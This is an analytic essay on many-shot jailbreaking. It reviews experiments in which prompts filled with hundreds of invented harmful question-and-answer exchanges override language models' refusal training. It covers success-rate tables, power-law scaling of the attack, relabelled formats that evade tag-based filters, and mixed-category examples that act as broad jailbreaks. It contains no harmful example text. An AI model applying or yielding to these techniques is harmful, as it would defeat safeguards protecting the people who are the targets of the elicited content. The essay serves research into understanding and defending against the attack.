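# Many-shot jailbreaking and whether context overrides safety training

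## Safety training, context and learning from examples in a prompt

A many-shot jailbreak is a way of getting a language model to answer requests that its developers trained it to refuse. The attacker fills the prompt with dozens or hundreds of invented exchanges in which an AI assistant answers harmful questions, then puts the real question at the end. Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024) reports that a model will probably still refuse after a handful of these exchanges but tends to answer after a very large number (the tests went up to 256).

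The attack changes only the text before the final question and leaves the model itself unchanged. The model's training and its prompt then influence its behaviour in opposing directions.

### From predicting text to refusing requests

A language model is a neural network that takes text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. To produce a reply, software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the model again on the longer text, repeating this for every token.

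The probabilities come first from pretraining, in which developers adjust the network's weights (its numerical parameters) until it predicts well what comes next in an enormous collection of books, articles, code and forum conversations. Predicting well takes a lot of knowledge. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a text that opens with 347 × 28 and the start of a worked solution, which a model can continue reliably only if it has learned long multiplication. Similarly, to continue a story or a forum argument, the model needs some representation of what the characters want and how they talk.

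Pretraining alone does not make a model an assistant. Given a question, a pretrained model may produce another question if the text so far looks like an exam paper. Developers can still get a rough assistant out of it by formatting the input as a dialogue between a user and an assistant and having the model continue from the start of the assistant's turn. Marks and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment that placed fourteen conversations with a helpful assistant before the user's request. These conversations made a helpful reply the most likely continuation without changing the model's weights. A many-shot jailbreak works the same way, but its example conversations make a harmful reply more likely.

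Modern assistants rely on post-training as well as the prompt. Post-training follows pretraining and usually combines two methods. In supervised fine-tuning, developers adjust the weights so that the model's replies come to resemble a set of example conversations. In reinforcement learning, the model writes replies, some process scores them, and each update makes the high-scoring ones more probable. Safety training is the part of post-training that teaches the model to refuse harmful requests and behave well. Developers can leave it out, so a model can learn to follow instructions without learning to refuse harmful ones. In *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, the 2024 paper that measured the attack, Anil, Durmus and colleagues wrote their harmful exchanges with a "helpful-only" model, which was tuned to follow instructions but had no harmlessness training.

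Developers want safety training to produce a disposition that holds across circumstances, not just in conversations that resemble the training data. But a safety-trained model still generates text by repeatedly predicting the next token, and a refusal is a continuation that training has made very probable after a harmful request. The weights determine how the model responds to any given text, so its response still depends on the text it is given.

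### How much a model can read

A model's context is everything it reads before it writes its next words, and the context window is the most text it can take in at once. Anthropic's developer documentation page *Context windows* compares the window to a working memory, as distinct from the large body of text the model trained on. The window includes the developer's standing instructions, every message so far, documents and images, descriptions of the tools the model may use, the results those tools return, and the reply in progress. Each reply becomes part of the input for the next turn, so the model rereads its own earlier words throughout a long conversation.

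At the start of 2023 a typical context window held around 4,000 tokens, which Anthropic compares to a long essay. That is about 3,000 words by ITPro's rule of thumb of 750 words per 1,000 tokens. By late 2026 a million tokens had become the ordinary size for a leading model, or roughly 2,500 pages by Anthropic's estimate that 200,000 tokens is about 500 pages. Anthropic's *Models overview* lists a million tokens for all four models in the current Claude line, and TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) gives the same figure for Google's Gemini 4 family. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* puts that model's window at 1,050,000 tokens, of which up to 922,000 can be input. In December 2026 the start-up Subquadratic claimed a window of 4 million tokens for the model it announced in *Introducing SubQ Savant, an Ultra-Long Context Reasoning Model* (2026).

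Larger context windows let an attacker include more examples. Ackerman and Panickssery (2025), in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, fit 48 harmful question-and-answer pairs into a limit of 8,192 tokens, or about 170 tokens a pair. At that length, the context windows of early 2023 could hold about two dozen pairs, while a window of a million tokens can hold nearly 6,000.

Anthropic warns developers that a model's accuracy and recall get worse as the token count grows, an effect it calls "context rot". A many-shot prompt is both long and full of harmful examples, so either its length or its examples could in principle weaken a model's refusals.

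### Learning from examples in the prompt

A capable language model will continue the prompt "dog, chien; house, maison; bread, pain; water," with "eau". The prompt does not mention French or ask for a translation. The model picks up the task from the three completed pairs and will translate the next English word on the list too. If the user deletes the pairs, the effect disappears, because the model's weights have not changed.

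This is in-context learning, and it came to wide attention with GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model, which Brown, Mann and colleagues presented in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020). A shot is one example, here usually a question and its answer. They compared prompts with no examples ("zero-shot"), with one ("one-shot") and with as many as would fit ("few-shot"), which was usually between 10 and 100 in GPT-3's window of 2,048 tokens. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, GPT-3 got 64.3% right with no examples, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with the few-shot prompt. The examples in a test like this don't contain the answer to the question being asked, so the gain presumably comes from their drawing out knowledge that the model already had. Brown and colleagues also found that larger models gained more from the examples than smaller ones.

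What kind of learning this is remains open. Brown and colleagues chose terms that stay neutral on whether the model learns a new task from the prompt or recognises one it met in pretraining. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) suggests that, at a general level, it can be interpreted as a form of pattern completion. This fits the loop described above, since after a column of English words with their French equivalents, a French word usually comes next. The pattern can also be unfamiliar. Ackerman and Panickssery used a test in which each example is a row of sixteen ones and zeros followed by a row of sixteen "evens" and "odds", with no explanation. Models have to work out the rule from the examples, and up to a point they do better with more of them.

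Developers value in-context learning because it lets a user show the model a format, a style or an odd classification scheme without retraining it. Anthropic describes many-shot jailbreaking as a special case of in-context learning. If that is right, making models less responsive to examples in order to prevent the attack would also weaken an ability that customers use every day.

### Role tags

A model reads one unbroken run of tokens, so chat software uses role tags to mark who is speaking. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) defines a role tag as the complete sequence of tokens that a model's chat format requires to open or close a role, which often includes special symbols, line breaks and the name of the role. Almost all chat models have a system role for the developer's standing instructions, a user role and an assistant role, and many have another for the output of tools. The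 tokens differ a good deal between model families, as *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) documents, but the roles are much the same.

Post-training gives the roles different meanings. Ackerman and Panickssery spell out how:

- System text is authoritative. In training the model sees only system instructions that are acceptable, and the rewarded replies follow them.
- User and tool text can be anything. It comes from some process that does not share the model's limits, and it may contain typos, abuse or harmful requests.
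- Assistant text is usually the model's own output, following the user's instructions while keeping within limits on harm. It is also the text that training optimises.

During training, then, whatever stands under the assistant's tag earlier in a conversation is nearly always a record of good conduct by the model itself. A model with that history has had little occasion to learn to distrust text under the tag, and a lot of practice in carrying on consistently from it. (This is an argument from how training works. It does not show that any particular model represents the text as "mine".)

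Outside training, nothing guarantees that the record of the model's earlier replies is genuine. The model keeps no memory of a conversation between replies, so the software gives it the whole history each time. According to *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (2026), the assistant role holds the model's previous replies and, occasionally, example answers written by the application's developer. The two look alike in the prompt. A developer can write a few example answers under the assistant's tag to set a house style, and an attacker can use the same method to insert hundreds of made-up replies.

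Some barriers make it harder to insert an invented history. Anthropic's models write out their reasoning in thinking blocks before they reply. Anthropic signs these blocks cryptographically, and its programming interface returns an error if anyone has altered one. When Anil and colleagues studied the attack, public chat products such as ChatGPT and Claude.ai did not let users insert an invented history, so the plain form of the attack required access to the programming interface that developers use.

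### Two ways to measure a jailbreak

The more intuitive measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that a judge decides the model answered. The judge is usually another program. Anil and colleagues used a classifier that detects refusals, while Ackerman and Panickssery asked two commercial models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4 Turbo, whether each reply was appropriate. The success rate therefore depends in part on the judge. It can also miss large changes when harmful answers are rare. If extra examples raise the chance of a harmful answer a hundredfold, from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000, a test with a hundred requests will most likely show 0% both times.

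Negative log-likelihood picks up that kind of change. The experimenter fixes a particular harmful answer in advance, reads off the probability the model gives to it, and takes minus the logarithm. For a probability of 1 in 1,000 the calculation is −ln(0.001) ≈ 6.9. For 1 in 100,000 it is about 11.5, for even odds about 0.7, and for certainty 0. Lower means likelier, and every tenfold rise in probability takes off 2.3. For a prompt with *n* examples, Anil and colleagues write the quantity as the average of

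−log P(a\* | q₁, a₁, …, qₙ, aₙ, q\*)

where q₁, a₁ and so on are the example questions and their harmful answers, q\* is the final question, and a\* is the harmful answer whose probability they are tracking. They average over many draws of the examples and of the final pair.

An answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so a long answer can have a high negative log-likelihood even when the model is quite willing to give it. For example, if the model gives each token of a 50-token answer a probability of 0.9, the whole answer has a probability of about 1 in 190 and a negative log-likelihood of about 5.3, while the average per token is only 0.1. Some papers report the total and others, including Ackerman and Panickssery, report the per-token average, so values from different papers are often not comparable. The measure also covers only one fixed wording. A model may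 give that wording a low probability and still answer the request harmfully in other words, which is why Ackerman and Panickssery call the measure a proxy for jailbreak success and check it against replies that the model actually generates.

### The question

Many-shot jailbreaking can undo a model's refusal with enough invented exchanges, which raises the question of how firm the disposition to refuse was. The model refused reliably under the conditions its developers had in mind, and the attack changed only the model's input. This can be interpreted in three ways.

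Safety training may give a model only a weak prior that the assistant in the text is harmless, which each harmful example weakens a little until the evidence outweighs it. *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting*, a 2026 paper on attacks that combine text and images, proposes a recent version of this explanation. A second possibility is that safety training works reliably in the contexts it covered, but those never included hundreds of harmful exchanges. A third is that pretraining and instruction training rewarded following the context, so a model that continues a run of harmful answers is doing what it learned to do, and refusal is an exception that has to compete with that general tendency.

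## What the many-shot experiments found

Researchers were jailbreaking models with examples before context windows could hold hundreds of them. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreak and Guard Aligned Language Models with Only Few In-Context Demonstrations*, placed between one and twenty harmful question-and-answer pairs in front of a harmful request. They drew the questions at random from AdvBench, a public list of about 500 harmful requests, and got the answers by running a different attack on Vicuna, a small open model. An attacker has to create the pairs only once, since they can go in front of any request to any model.

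GPT-4 answered 0% of the AdvBench requests with no examples, 1% with five, 46% with ten, 79% with fifteen and 81% with twenty. On HarmBench, which has its own requests and judge, it answered 11% with no examples, 12% with five and 65% with twenty. Small open models needed fewer examples. With ten, the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 answered 58% and Vicuna 87%. These models' 4,096-token context windows limited Wei and colleagues to fifteen examples, or ten for Llama 2 because of its long system message.

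### Hundreds of examples

Anil and colleagues tested prompts with up to 256 examples and nearly 70,000 tokens. They ran most of their experiments on Claude 2.0 and some on GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Mistral 7B and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2. These models all date from 2023, so the success rates below describe systems several generations old. They left out Google's models because Google did not give outsiders access to the token probabilities needed for the likelihood measurements.

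They used three kinds of task:

- **Malicious requests.** A helpful-only model wrote about 10,000 questions that break the usage policies of the large developers, in four categories. The harmful behaviour is to answer them.
- **Malevolent personality.** These are yes/no questions from an existing test set that probe for traits such as psychopathy, narcissism and Machiavellianism. The harmful behaviour is to give the answer that displays the trait.
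- **Insults.** These are 568 innocent questions that people had written for a different purpose, on subjects like cooking or buying a guitar. The harmful behaviour is to insult the user.

To compare prompts of different lengths fairly, Anil and colleagues built the longest prompt first and then cut examples from its beginning to make the shorter ones. The final question therefore stayed the same at every length. These are the shares of malicious requests that Claude 2.0 answered, in percent:

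| Examples in the prompt | Violent or hateful | Deception | Discrimination | Illegal or regulated goods |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| 8 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| 16 | 0.0 | 5.9 | 2.0 | 0.4 |
| 32 | 3.9 | 18.4 | 8.2 | 11.7 |
| 64 | 13.7 | 36.7 | 33.2 | 31.3 |
| 128 | 28.9 | 51.2 | 64.5 | 39.8 |
| 205 | 39.1 | 72.7 | 67.6 | 57.4 |

Anil and colleagues summarise the result by saying that the attack doesn't work at all with 5 examples and works consistently with 256. Their table matches the first claim, with no category above about 1% at eight examples or fewer. It supports the second claim less well, because its results for malicious requests stop at 205 examples, where Claude 2.0 still refused between a quarter and three fifths of the requests, depending on the category. They also report that these success rates don't plateau. This fits three of the four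 categories in the table, but the rate for discrimination rose only three points over the last step.

The other two tasks were easier for the attacker. Claude 2.0 insulted the user more than half the time after about eight examples and more than 90% of the time after 256. On the psychopathy questions, all five models gave the malevolent answer nearly every time once the prompt held more than about 128 examples. So the number of examples needed depends a lot on what the attacker wants. Violent content was the most resistant category, plausibly because safety training had pushed hardest against it, but the experiments don't test that.

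### The power law

The more striking finding was the regularity of the increase. Anil and colleagues tracked the negative log-likelihood of particular harmful answers and found that for every task it followed

−E[log P(harmful answer | *n* examples)] = C·n^(−α) + K

The left-hand side is the average negative log-likelihood. On the right:

- *n* is the number of examples.
- C sets the height of the curve. If K is zero, C is the value with one example. A model that starts out very unlikely to give the harmful answer has a high C. This is the intercept.
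- α is the exponent, which sets how fast the curve falls. Doubling the number of examples multiplies the first term by 2^(−α). That is about 0.71 for α = 0.5 and 0.84 for α = 0.25.
- K is a floor that the curve approaches but never crosses, however many examples the attacker adds.

When K is zero, log(NLL) = log C − α log *n*, which is a straight line on a log-log plot. A positive K makes the curve flatten as *n* grows.

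The formula also gives the price of an attack. Suppose the attacker needs to bring the negative log-likelihood down to some level *t*, and K is zero. Setting C·n^(−α) = *t* and solving for *n* gives

n = (C/t)^(1/α)

If C = 8, *t* = 0.5 and α = 0.5, the attacker needs 16² = 256 examples. For a one-word answer, this value of *t* means a probability of about 61%. If the developer doubles C to 16, the attacker needs 32² = 1,024 examples, four times as many. With α = 0.25, the attacker needs 16⁴ = 65,536 examples when C = 8, and doubling C multiplies that by sixteen, to 1,048,576. At 170 tokens a pair, 1,024 examples take about 174,000 tokens, which fit easily into a million-token window, while 1,048,576 examples would take about 178 million.

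Raising C therefore protects a model with a limited context window, by an amount that depends on α, but the attack still works if the prompt is long enough. This matters because safety training, in the same experiments, mostly raised C and left α unchanged. If the floor K is above *t*, however, the attack fails no matter how many examples the prompt contains.

The simple law cannot be right at the very start of the curve, because n^(−α) goes to infinity as *n* goes to zero, while a model with no examples in its prompt still gives the harmful answer some definite probability. Anil and colleagues therefore also fitted a bounded version,

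NLL(n) = C·(1 + n/n₀)^(−α) + K

in which the curve stays nearly flat until the number of examples gets to around n₀ and then falls as before. It fitted the psychopathy questions well for models of four sizes, even when there were few examples. They point out that this could simply be because the formula has one more parameter to adjust.

### The same curve on harmless tasks

If many-shot jailbreaking is ordinary in-context learning with harmful content, harmless tasks should produce the same kind of curve. Anil and colleagues tested this on six public question sets unrelated to safety, including TriviaQA, the logic puzzles of LogiQA, and CommonsenseQA. They used the pretrained model from which Anthropic made Claude 2.0. The negative log-likelihood of the correct answers also fell along power laws.

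They call this "some evidence" that the two have related mechanisms, and I think that is about the right strength. Power laws turn up in a great many places, so two processes can share one without sharing a cause. They did work out a toy model to show why in-context learning might produce the shape:

1. The early layers of the network condense each example into a vector.
2. In a middle layer, one attention head (a component that moves information between positions in the text) averages these vectors and passes the average to the final question.
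3. The later layers answer the question using that average.

As the number of examples *n* grows, the typical error in the average shrinks as 1/√*n*. Errors in opposite directions cancel to first order, so the expected success rate approaches its limit as 1/*n*, a power law with exponent 1. Nobody had confirmed that a real model works like this, and Anil and colleagues leave the test to future work. The toy model also predicts one fixed exponent, but the measured exponents varied with model size.

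Harmless tasks can also show whether examples only bring out what a model already does or can push it against its training. Agarwal, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Many-Shot In-Context Learning*, tested this on Gemini 1.5 Pro, whose million-token context window let them use up to 8,192 examples on some tasks. In one experiment, the model had to label sentences from financial news as negative, neutral or positive, but the examples rotated the labels, using "neutral" for negative sentences, "positive" for neutral ones and "negative" for positive ones. With few examples the model did badly, presumably because it kept using the words in their normal sense. With many examples, it came close to its accuracy with the ordinary labels.

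The model's confidence fell at first and then rose sharply. Agarwal and colleagues read this as the examples gradually overcoming the bias from pretraining. The pattern resembles a jailbreak, where a handful of examples has no visible effect and a hundred have a large one. But Gemini learned the meaning of "negative" in pretraining, and nobody had trained it to keep that meaning when examples contradicted it, whereas refusals come from training that developers meant to withstand attackers.

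### Larger models

Anil and colleagues also compared models of different sizes from the Claude 2.0 family, all trained with reinforcement learning. Larger models needed fewer examples to reach a given probability of the harmful answer, because their curves were steeper. This is worrying if it holds generally, because the skill that helps larger models learn tasks from a prompt would also make them easier to attack.

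The finding that larger models have steeper curves doesn't seem to hold on every task. In an appendix, "Many-shot Jailbreaking" fits curves for an older family of models with up to 52 billion parameters. On TruthfulQA, which asks questions that invite common misconceptions, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, one exponent fitted all sizes, and greater size only moved the curve down. On the psychopathy questions, a single exponent didn't fit these older models either. I would take the steeper curves as a finding about some behaviours, including the malevolent ones tested, rather than a law about size.

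### What the examples have to look like

Because a developer might try to detect the attack by its format, such as a long run of invented user and assistant turns inside one message, Anil and colleagues tested other formats on the insults task. They swapped the user and assistant tags, translated them into another language, or replaced them with "Question" and "Answer". These changes shifted the intercept considerably but left the exponent about the same. They also seemed to make the attack more effective. One explanation the researchers offer is that the altered prompts look less like the conversations in the model's safety training.

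A model can follow a dialogue even when its speakers have the wrong labels. To study how, Anil and colleagues averaged the difference between a model's internal activations at user tags and at assistant tags over 1,000 conversations, which gave them a direction representing "assistant rather than user". They then replaced the tags with unrelated words, such as "banana" and "orange", and measured how the activations at those words aligned with that direction. The words took on the right roles within the first few exchanges. This happened even when the assistant spoke first, an unfamiliar order for the model, and the two words started out with their roles reversed. So the model learns who is speaking from the pattern of the conversation, and a filter that looks for particular tags would be easy to get around.

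The content of the examples matters more than their format. In the main experiments, the examples and the final question came from the same category, but an attacker may not be able to produce examples of the information they want. Anil and colleagues also tested final questions about deception with examples from other categories. Examples about discrimination alone failed, but a mix of examples from every category except deception worked as well as examples about deception. Results were similar for the other categories, although leaving out the target category usually weakened the attack somewhat.

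This suggests that the model picks up something more general than a topic. If two hundred pairs are all about discrimination, the simplest pattern is that the assistant answers questions about discrimination, but if they cover many kinds of harm, the simplest pattern is that it answers anything. Anil and colleagues speculate that a long and varied enough prompt might work as a "universal" jailbreak for any request. They tested only four categories, so this is an extrapolation, particularly for the areas that motivated the question, such as biological weapons.

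Attackers can also combine the examples with other methods. One known jailbreak exploits the conflict between being helpful and refusing, and adding it to every example made harmful answers more likely at every prompt length. A string of tokens that a search algorithm had optimised to break the model had a large effect when the prompt contained no examples, but much less effect when it contained many.

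### How far the success rates depend on the judge

A separate part of the same team repeated the attack on Claude 2.0 with its own code, using 200 requests from HarmBench. With 128 examples, the attack succeeded on 31% of the requests. The best other automated attack that HarmBench's makers had tried on Claude 2.0 succeeded on 2%. Using other attacks to help phrase the example questions raised the rate to about 40%. This is a useful check on the code and the choice of requests, but it is not a fully independent replication, since the researchers were colleagues and the model was the same.

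The two experiments also used different judges. For the main results, Anil and colleagues gave Claude 2.0 about a dozen labelled examples and had it classify each reply as a refusal or potentially harmful. It agreed with human labels on about 98% of 2,000 replies. For HarmBench they used GPT-4, which judged whether the reply carried out the harmful behaviour or clearly attempted it. GPT-4 agreed with HarmBench's own labels on 91% of 200,000 samples. Where they disagreed, HarmBench's label usually marked the reply as harmful. After reading many of these cases, the team thought GPT-4 was more often right.

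Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, found disagreements much larger than 9% when they ran eight kinds of attack on three small open models and scored the results in three ways. One attack translates the harmful request into a language that is rare in training data, such as Zulu or Scots Gaelic. A judge that looks for stock refusal phrases counted 96.0% of these attempts as successes, and a trained classifier counted 62.7%. A language model that graded each reply on whether it refused and on how specific and convincing it was counted 2.7%. Many of the replies contained no refusal because the model had only translated the request back into English.

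Nguyen and colleagues also reran the attack of Wei and colleagues with twenty examples, and it did very little. Llama 2 answered nothing under any judge. Qwen3-8B, the newest of the three, got to 2% at most. Vicuna reached 44% with the language-model judge, but it had answered 24% of the bare requests. This is far from the 87% that Vicuna gave with ten examples in the original work. There are at least two possible reasons:

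- **The window.** The rerun gave Llama 2 and Vicuna a context of 2,048 tokens. The original experiments could fit only ten to fifteen examples into twice that, so much of the attack was probably cut off.
- **The requests.** The rerun used 50 AdvBench requests, a selection that leaves out duplicates and near-duplicates. Wei and colleagues took their example questions from the full list, so some of them may have nearly matched the request under test. The lower figure for GPT-4 on HarmBench (65% against 81%) fits this, though the two benchmarks differ in other ways.

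Neither of these explains the Qwen3 result well. Better safety training might explain it, but one small model and 50 requests are weak evidence for that.

The measured success rate also depends on the number of attempts. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. For *p* = 1% and 90 attempts, that is about 60%. Nguyen and colleagues put each unchanged request to Llama 2 a hundred times, with no attack, and counted a request as a success if the judge accepted any reply. The success rate was 100% with the phrase-matching judge, 50% with the language-model judge, and about 42% in an informal reading by hand. They note that they didn't repeat the whole experiment or validate the language-model judge on this task.

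A many-shot jailbreaking figure such as 31% or 73% should always be reported with the judge and requests used to measure it. The rise with the number of examples is more reliable than any single figure, because the judge and requests stay fixed while the number of examples changes.

### What the likelihood curves say about behaviour

The likelihood measurements have the advantage of needing no judge. They also show the attack's effect with fewer examples. Between one and eight examples, the success rates on malicious requests stayed near zero, while the negative log-likelihood was already falling.

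How well a likelihood value predicts behaviour depends on the length of the answer. On the yes/no personality questions, the tracked answer is practically all of the model's behaviour, and the average probability of the harmful answer is at least e^(−NLL), where NLL is the average negative log-likelihood. An average NLL of 0.1 therefore means that the model gives the harmful answer at least 90% of the time. Higher averages are less informative. An average of 5 could mean that every question has an NLL of 5, and the model gives the harmful answer about 0.7% of the time, or that half the questions are at 0.1 and half at 9.9, and it does so about 45% of the time.

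The link between negative log-likelihood and how often the model answers is much weaker for paragraph-length answers. On the malicious requests, the negative log-likelihood stayed between roughly 400 and 560 as the number of examples rose from 1 to 64. A value of 400 corresponds to a probability of e^(−400), which is effectively zero. Yet with 64 examples, Claude 2.0 answered between 14% and 37% of these requests, because the measure gives the probability of only one fixed wording and the model answered in other words.

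K also can't really be zero for long answers, because even a model that always complied could not predict exactly which words a particular answer contains. So there is no natural level *t* at which a model counts as jailbroken, and the formula for the number of examples can't be applied straightforwardly to them.

The examples also teach style along with willingness. Anil and colleagues tracked the probability of answers that came from the same collection as the answers in the prompts. A model that reads a hundred of them will learn their length and layout, and this alone would make the next one more likely. Harmless tasks would show the same effect, so the matching curves don't separate learned style from increased willingness. The yes/no questions separate them better, because a one-word answer has hardly any style to learn, and the success rates on malicious requests show that the model's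 willingness changed too.

Agarwal and colleagues found direct evidence that likelihood and performance can come apart:

- On MATH (competition mathematics) and GPQA (graduate-level science questions), Gemini's accuracy fell once the prompt held more than about 125 examples. The negative log-likelihood of the correct solutions did not rise.
- When they used examples from MATH to help with GSM8K, the likelihood hardly changed, but accuracy kept improving.
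- Solutions written by people gave better likelihoods than solutions written by the model, although the model's own solutions often made better examples.

The proposed explanation is that a problem has many correct solutions, but the likelihood covers only one of them. A harmful request also has many possible answers, so the same limitation applies.

The curves are most reliable for comparing conditions on the same set of answers, such as two prompt formats or two stages of training, and least reliable for forecasting, which Anil and colleagues suggest as one use. For example, the hypothetical curves 8·n^(−0.5) and 8·n^(−0.55) + 0.2 differ by no more than about 3% between 1 and 64 examples, so ordinary measurement noise would hide the difference. But the first falls to 0.1 at 6,400 examples, while the second never falls below 0.2.

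## The view that safety training is a weak prior

One explanation of why harmful examples can overcome refusals is that pretraining teaches a model to continue text by every sort of writer, so it can produce many kinds of character, including an assistant that answers anything. Safety training makes this assistant improbable but doesn't remove it. Each harmful exchange in a prompt is evidence that the text contains this assistant, and enough of them make it more likely than one that refuses.

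On this view, the model's tendency to refuse is a prior, a starting probability that evidence can overturn. This fits several experimental results. The attack brings back harmful behaviour without changing the weights, so the ability must have survived training. Examples from several categories of harm can elicit harmful answers in a category they leave out, which makes sense if the examples are evidence about the assistant rather than about a topic. The view also explains why eight examples can have no visible effect while a hundred have a large one, though showing this takes a calculation.

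### Bayes' theorem applied to a prompt

Take two candidate behaviours: H, in which the assistant answers harmful requests, and S, in which it refuses them. Before any examples, the model gives H a small probability λ, the prior. Bayes' theorem gives the posterior, the probability of H after a set of examples D:

P(H | D) = λ·P(D | H) / [λ·P(D | H) + (1 − λ)·P(D | S)]

Here P(D | H) is the probability that an assistant of type H would have produced these examples. Dividing this formula by the matching one for S cancels the denominator and leaves the odds of H against S:

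P(H | D) / P(S | D) = [λ / (1 − λ)] × [P(D | H) / P(D | S)]

The probability of a run of examples is the product of the probabilities of each one given those before it, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. If every harmful example adds the same amount *g* on average, then after *n* of them

log odds = b + g·n, with b = ln(λ / (1 − λ))

*b* is the prior expressed as log odds, and it is negative when H starts out less likely than S. Log odds of zero mean that the two are equally likely. Log odds of L give H a probability of 1 / (1 + e^(−L)), which is an S-shaped function of L.

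Suppose that a harmful example is a hundred times likelier under H than under S, so that *g* is 4.6, and that the prior probability of H is one in a million. The odds of H are then about 1 to 10,000 after one example, 1 to 100 after two, even after three, and 100 to 1 after four. Each example multiplies the odds by the same factor, but a tester who counts harmful replies would see almost none until the third example.

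*Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting* derives the attack's success rate from the posterior. If p_H and p_S are the chances of a harmful reply under the harmful and safe behaviours, the attack succeeds with probability p_S + (p_H − p_S)·P(H | D). The success rate therefore levels off at p_H however many examples the attacker adds. Each example of refusal lowers the log odds of the harmful behaviour.

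The same team looked for the two behaviours inside a real model, Qwen3-VL-8B. They recorded its internal activations under different sets of examples, sorted them into one, two, three or four clusters, and scored each clustering with a criterion that rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters. Two clusters scored best by a wide margin (96,813, where lower is better, against 100,323 for three and 100,988 for one). This is weak support, because refusals and harmful answers are such different texts that their activations would probably fall into two clusters whether or not the model weighs one behaviour against the other.

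### A proof that such prompts exist

Before anyone had published many-shot results, Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, had turned the idea into a theorem. They give every sentence a score for some behaviour, from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good), and judge a model by the expected score of its next sentence. They then split the model's probability for any text into an ill-behaved part and a well-behaved part:

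P(text) = λ·P₋(text) + (1 − λ)·P₊(text)

Some such split is always possible, because pretraining text comes from many sources and one can sort the sources into two groups. The split applies to whole texts, so the weight on each part shifts as a text gets longer, just as the posterior does above. The theorem needs three assumptions about it:

- The ill-behaved part has some weight, so λ is above zero.
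- It stays ill-behaved. After any prompt at all, its expected score is at most γ, a negative number.
- The two parts stay distinguishable. In a text drawn from the ill-behaved part, each further sentence must on average favour that part by more than β in log probability, however long the text already is.

Given these, Wolf and colleagues prove that for any margin ε there is a prompt that pushes the model's expected score below γ + ε, and that it needs only this many sentences:

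length = [ln(1/λ) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4] / β

The proof is short:

1. Draw a text of *m* sentences from the ill-behaved part. On average, the log of P₋(text)/P₊(text) is more than β·*m*, so at least one text exceeds that value.
2. Use this text as the prompt. The weight on the well-behaved part, relative to the other, is now at most (1 − λ)/λ · e^(−β·m).
3. Scores run only from −1 to +1, so the model's expected score can differ from the ill-behaved part's by at most twice that ratio.
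4. The length in the formula makes this difference smaller than ε.

The number of sentences an attacker needs depends on the prior λ only through its logarithm, so if training makes the ill-behaved part a thousand times rarer, the attacker needs only 6.9/β more sentences. From experiments on the Llama family, Wolf and colleagues estimate ln(1/λ) at 18 to 30 and β at 5 to 20. Those values put λ between 1 in 10 trillion and 1 in 66 million, yet with ε = 0.1 the formula gives only about one to seven sentences.

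They tested this on the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model. Nobody can extract the ill-behaved part of a real model, so they fine-tuned a copy to be disagreeable, had the copy write prompts, and fed these to the original. The original's predictions converged on the copy's, and it became disagreeable after about three sentences, roughly as estimated. A system message asking for good behaviour delayed this by about one sentence. The test shows that a fine-tuned copy can stand in for the ill-behaved part well enough to produce working prompts. But being disagreeable is a mild fault, so the result is of little use for estimating how much text it would take to get weapons instructions.

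Wolf and colleagues extend the theorem to some common defences. A protective system message raises the required length of the attack prompt in proportion to its own length. Generating *k* replies and keeping the best-behaved one adds only ln(k)/β sentences. Conversation helps the defender more, because early refusals add evidence of good behaviour to the context, which the attacker then has to outweigh. A many-shot jailbreak avoids this because the attacker also writes the assistant's side of the conversation.

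The paper's abstract concludes that a process that weakens a bad behaviour without removing it altogether is not safe against adversarial prompts. This conclusion depends on the framework's assumption that the bad behaviour persists as a coherent character inside the model; a non-zero probability of harmful answers isn't enough. Suppose a model answers any harmful request with probability 1 in 1,000, whatever came before. It can give harmful answers, but no prompt makes them more likely, so the theorem doesn't cover it. An ill-behaved part that misbehaves most of the time, however long the text, would give long runs of harmful answers a probability that doesn't shrink to zero. This model gives a run of *n* harmful answers a probability of 1 in 1,000^n, so it can't contain such a part with any positive weight λ. The many-shot experiments are evidence that real models are closer to a mixture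 containing such a part than to this imaginary model.

In a side result, Wolf and colleagues found that the chat model's β was about five times the pretrained model's on the same measurement. They conjecture that reinforcement learning may lower the prior of bad behaviour but also make that behaviour more distinct, so that each sentence of evidence counts for more, though they leave the question open. If β rises fivefold, the numerator of the length formula must rise at least fivefold too, or a shorter prompt will be enough to elicit bad behaviour from the chat model than from the pretrained one.

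### Learning from examples as the source of the weakness

Millière (2023), a philosopher, argues for a similar conclusion in *The Alignment Problem in Context* without using Bayes' theorem. He argues that language models are useful largely because they can pick up a task from their prompt. Research suggests that they do this through something like a small training run, adjusting their internal predictions to fit the examples while their weights stay the same. If so, harmful examples act like temporary fine-tuning against the safety training. Real fine-tuning undoes safety training easily. Millière cites an experiment in which about 100 harmful question-and-answer pairs led a model to break its rules on more than 99% of new test questions.

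He also cites work in which fine-tuning skewed a model's guess about which task it faced but left its earlier abilities intact, so examples could bring them back. This is the closest his argument comes to the weak-prior view.

Millière concluded that longer context windows would give attackers more room to undo safety training, and that better training would only make them use longer prompts. The following year's many-shot experiments supported the first conclusion. They are also consistent with the second, to the extent that safety training mostly raised the intercept.

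His stronger claim is that the weakness comes with what makes models useful, so developers can't remove it without seriously damaging that usefulness. The support for this is thinner because, as he notes, most of the formal work on training-like processes inside networks uses toy models. The argument also has a gap. Users need a model to learn formats, labels and methods from examples, but few need it to learn from examples whether to refuse. The two are hard to separate because one mechanism serves both, but that doesn't rule out training a model to take a house style from its examples and ignore their evidence about harm.

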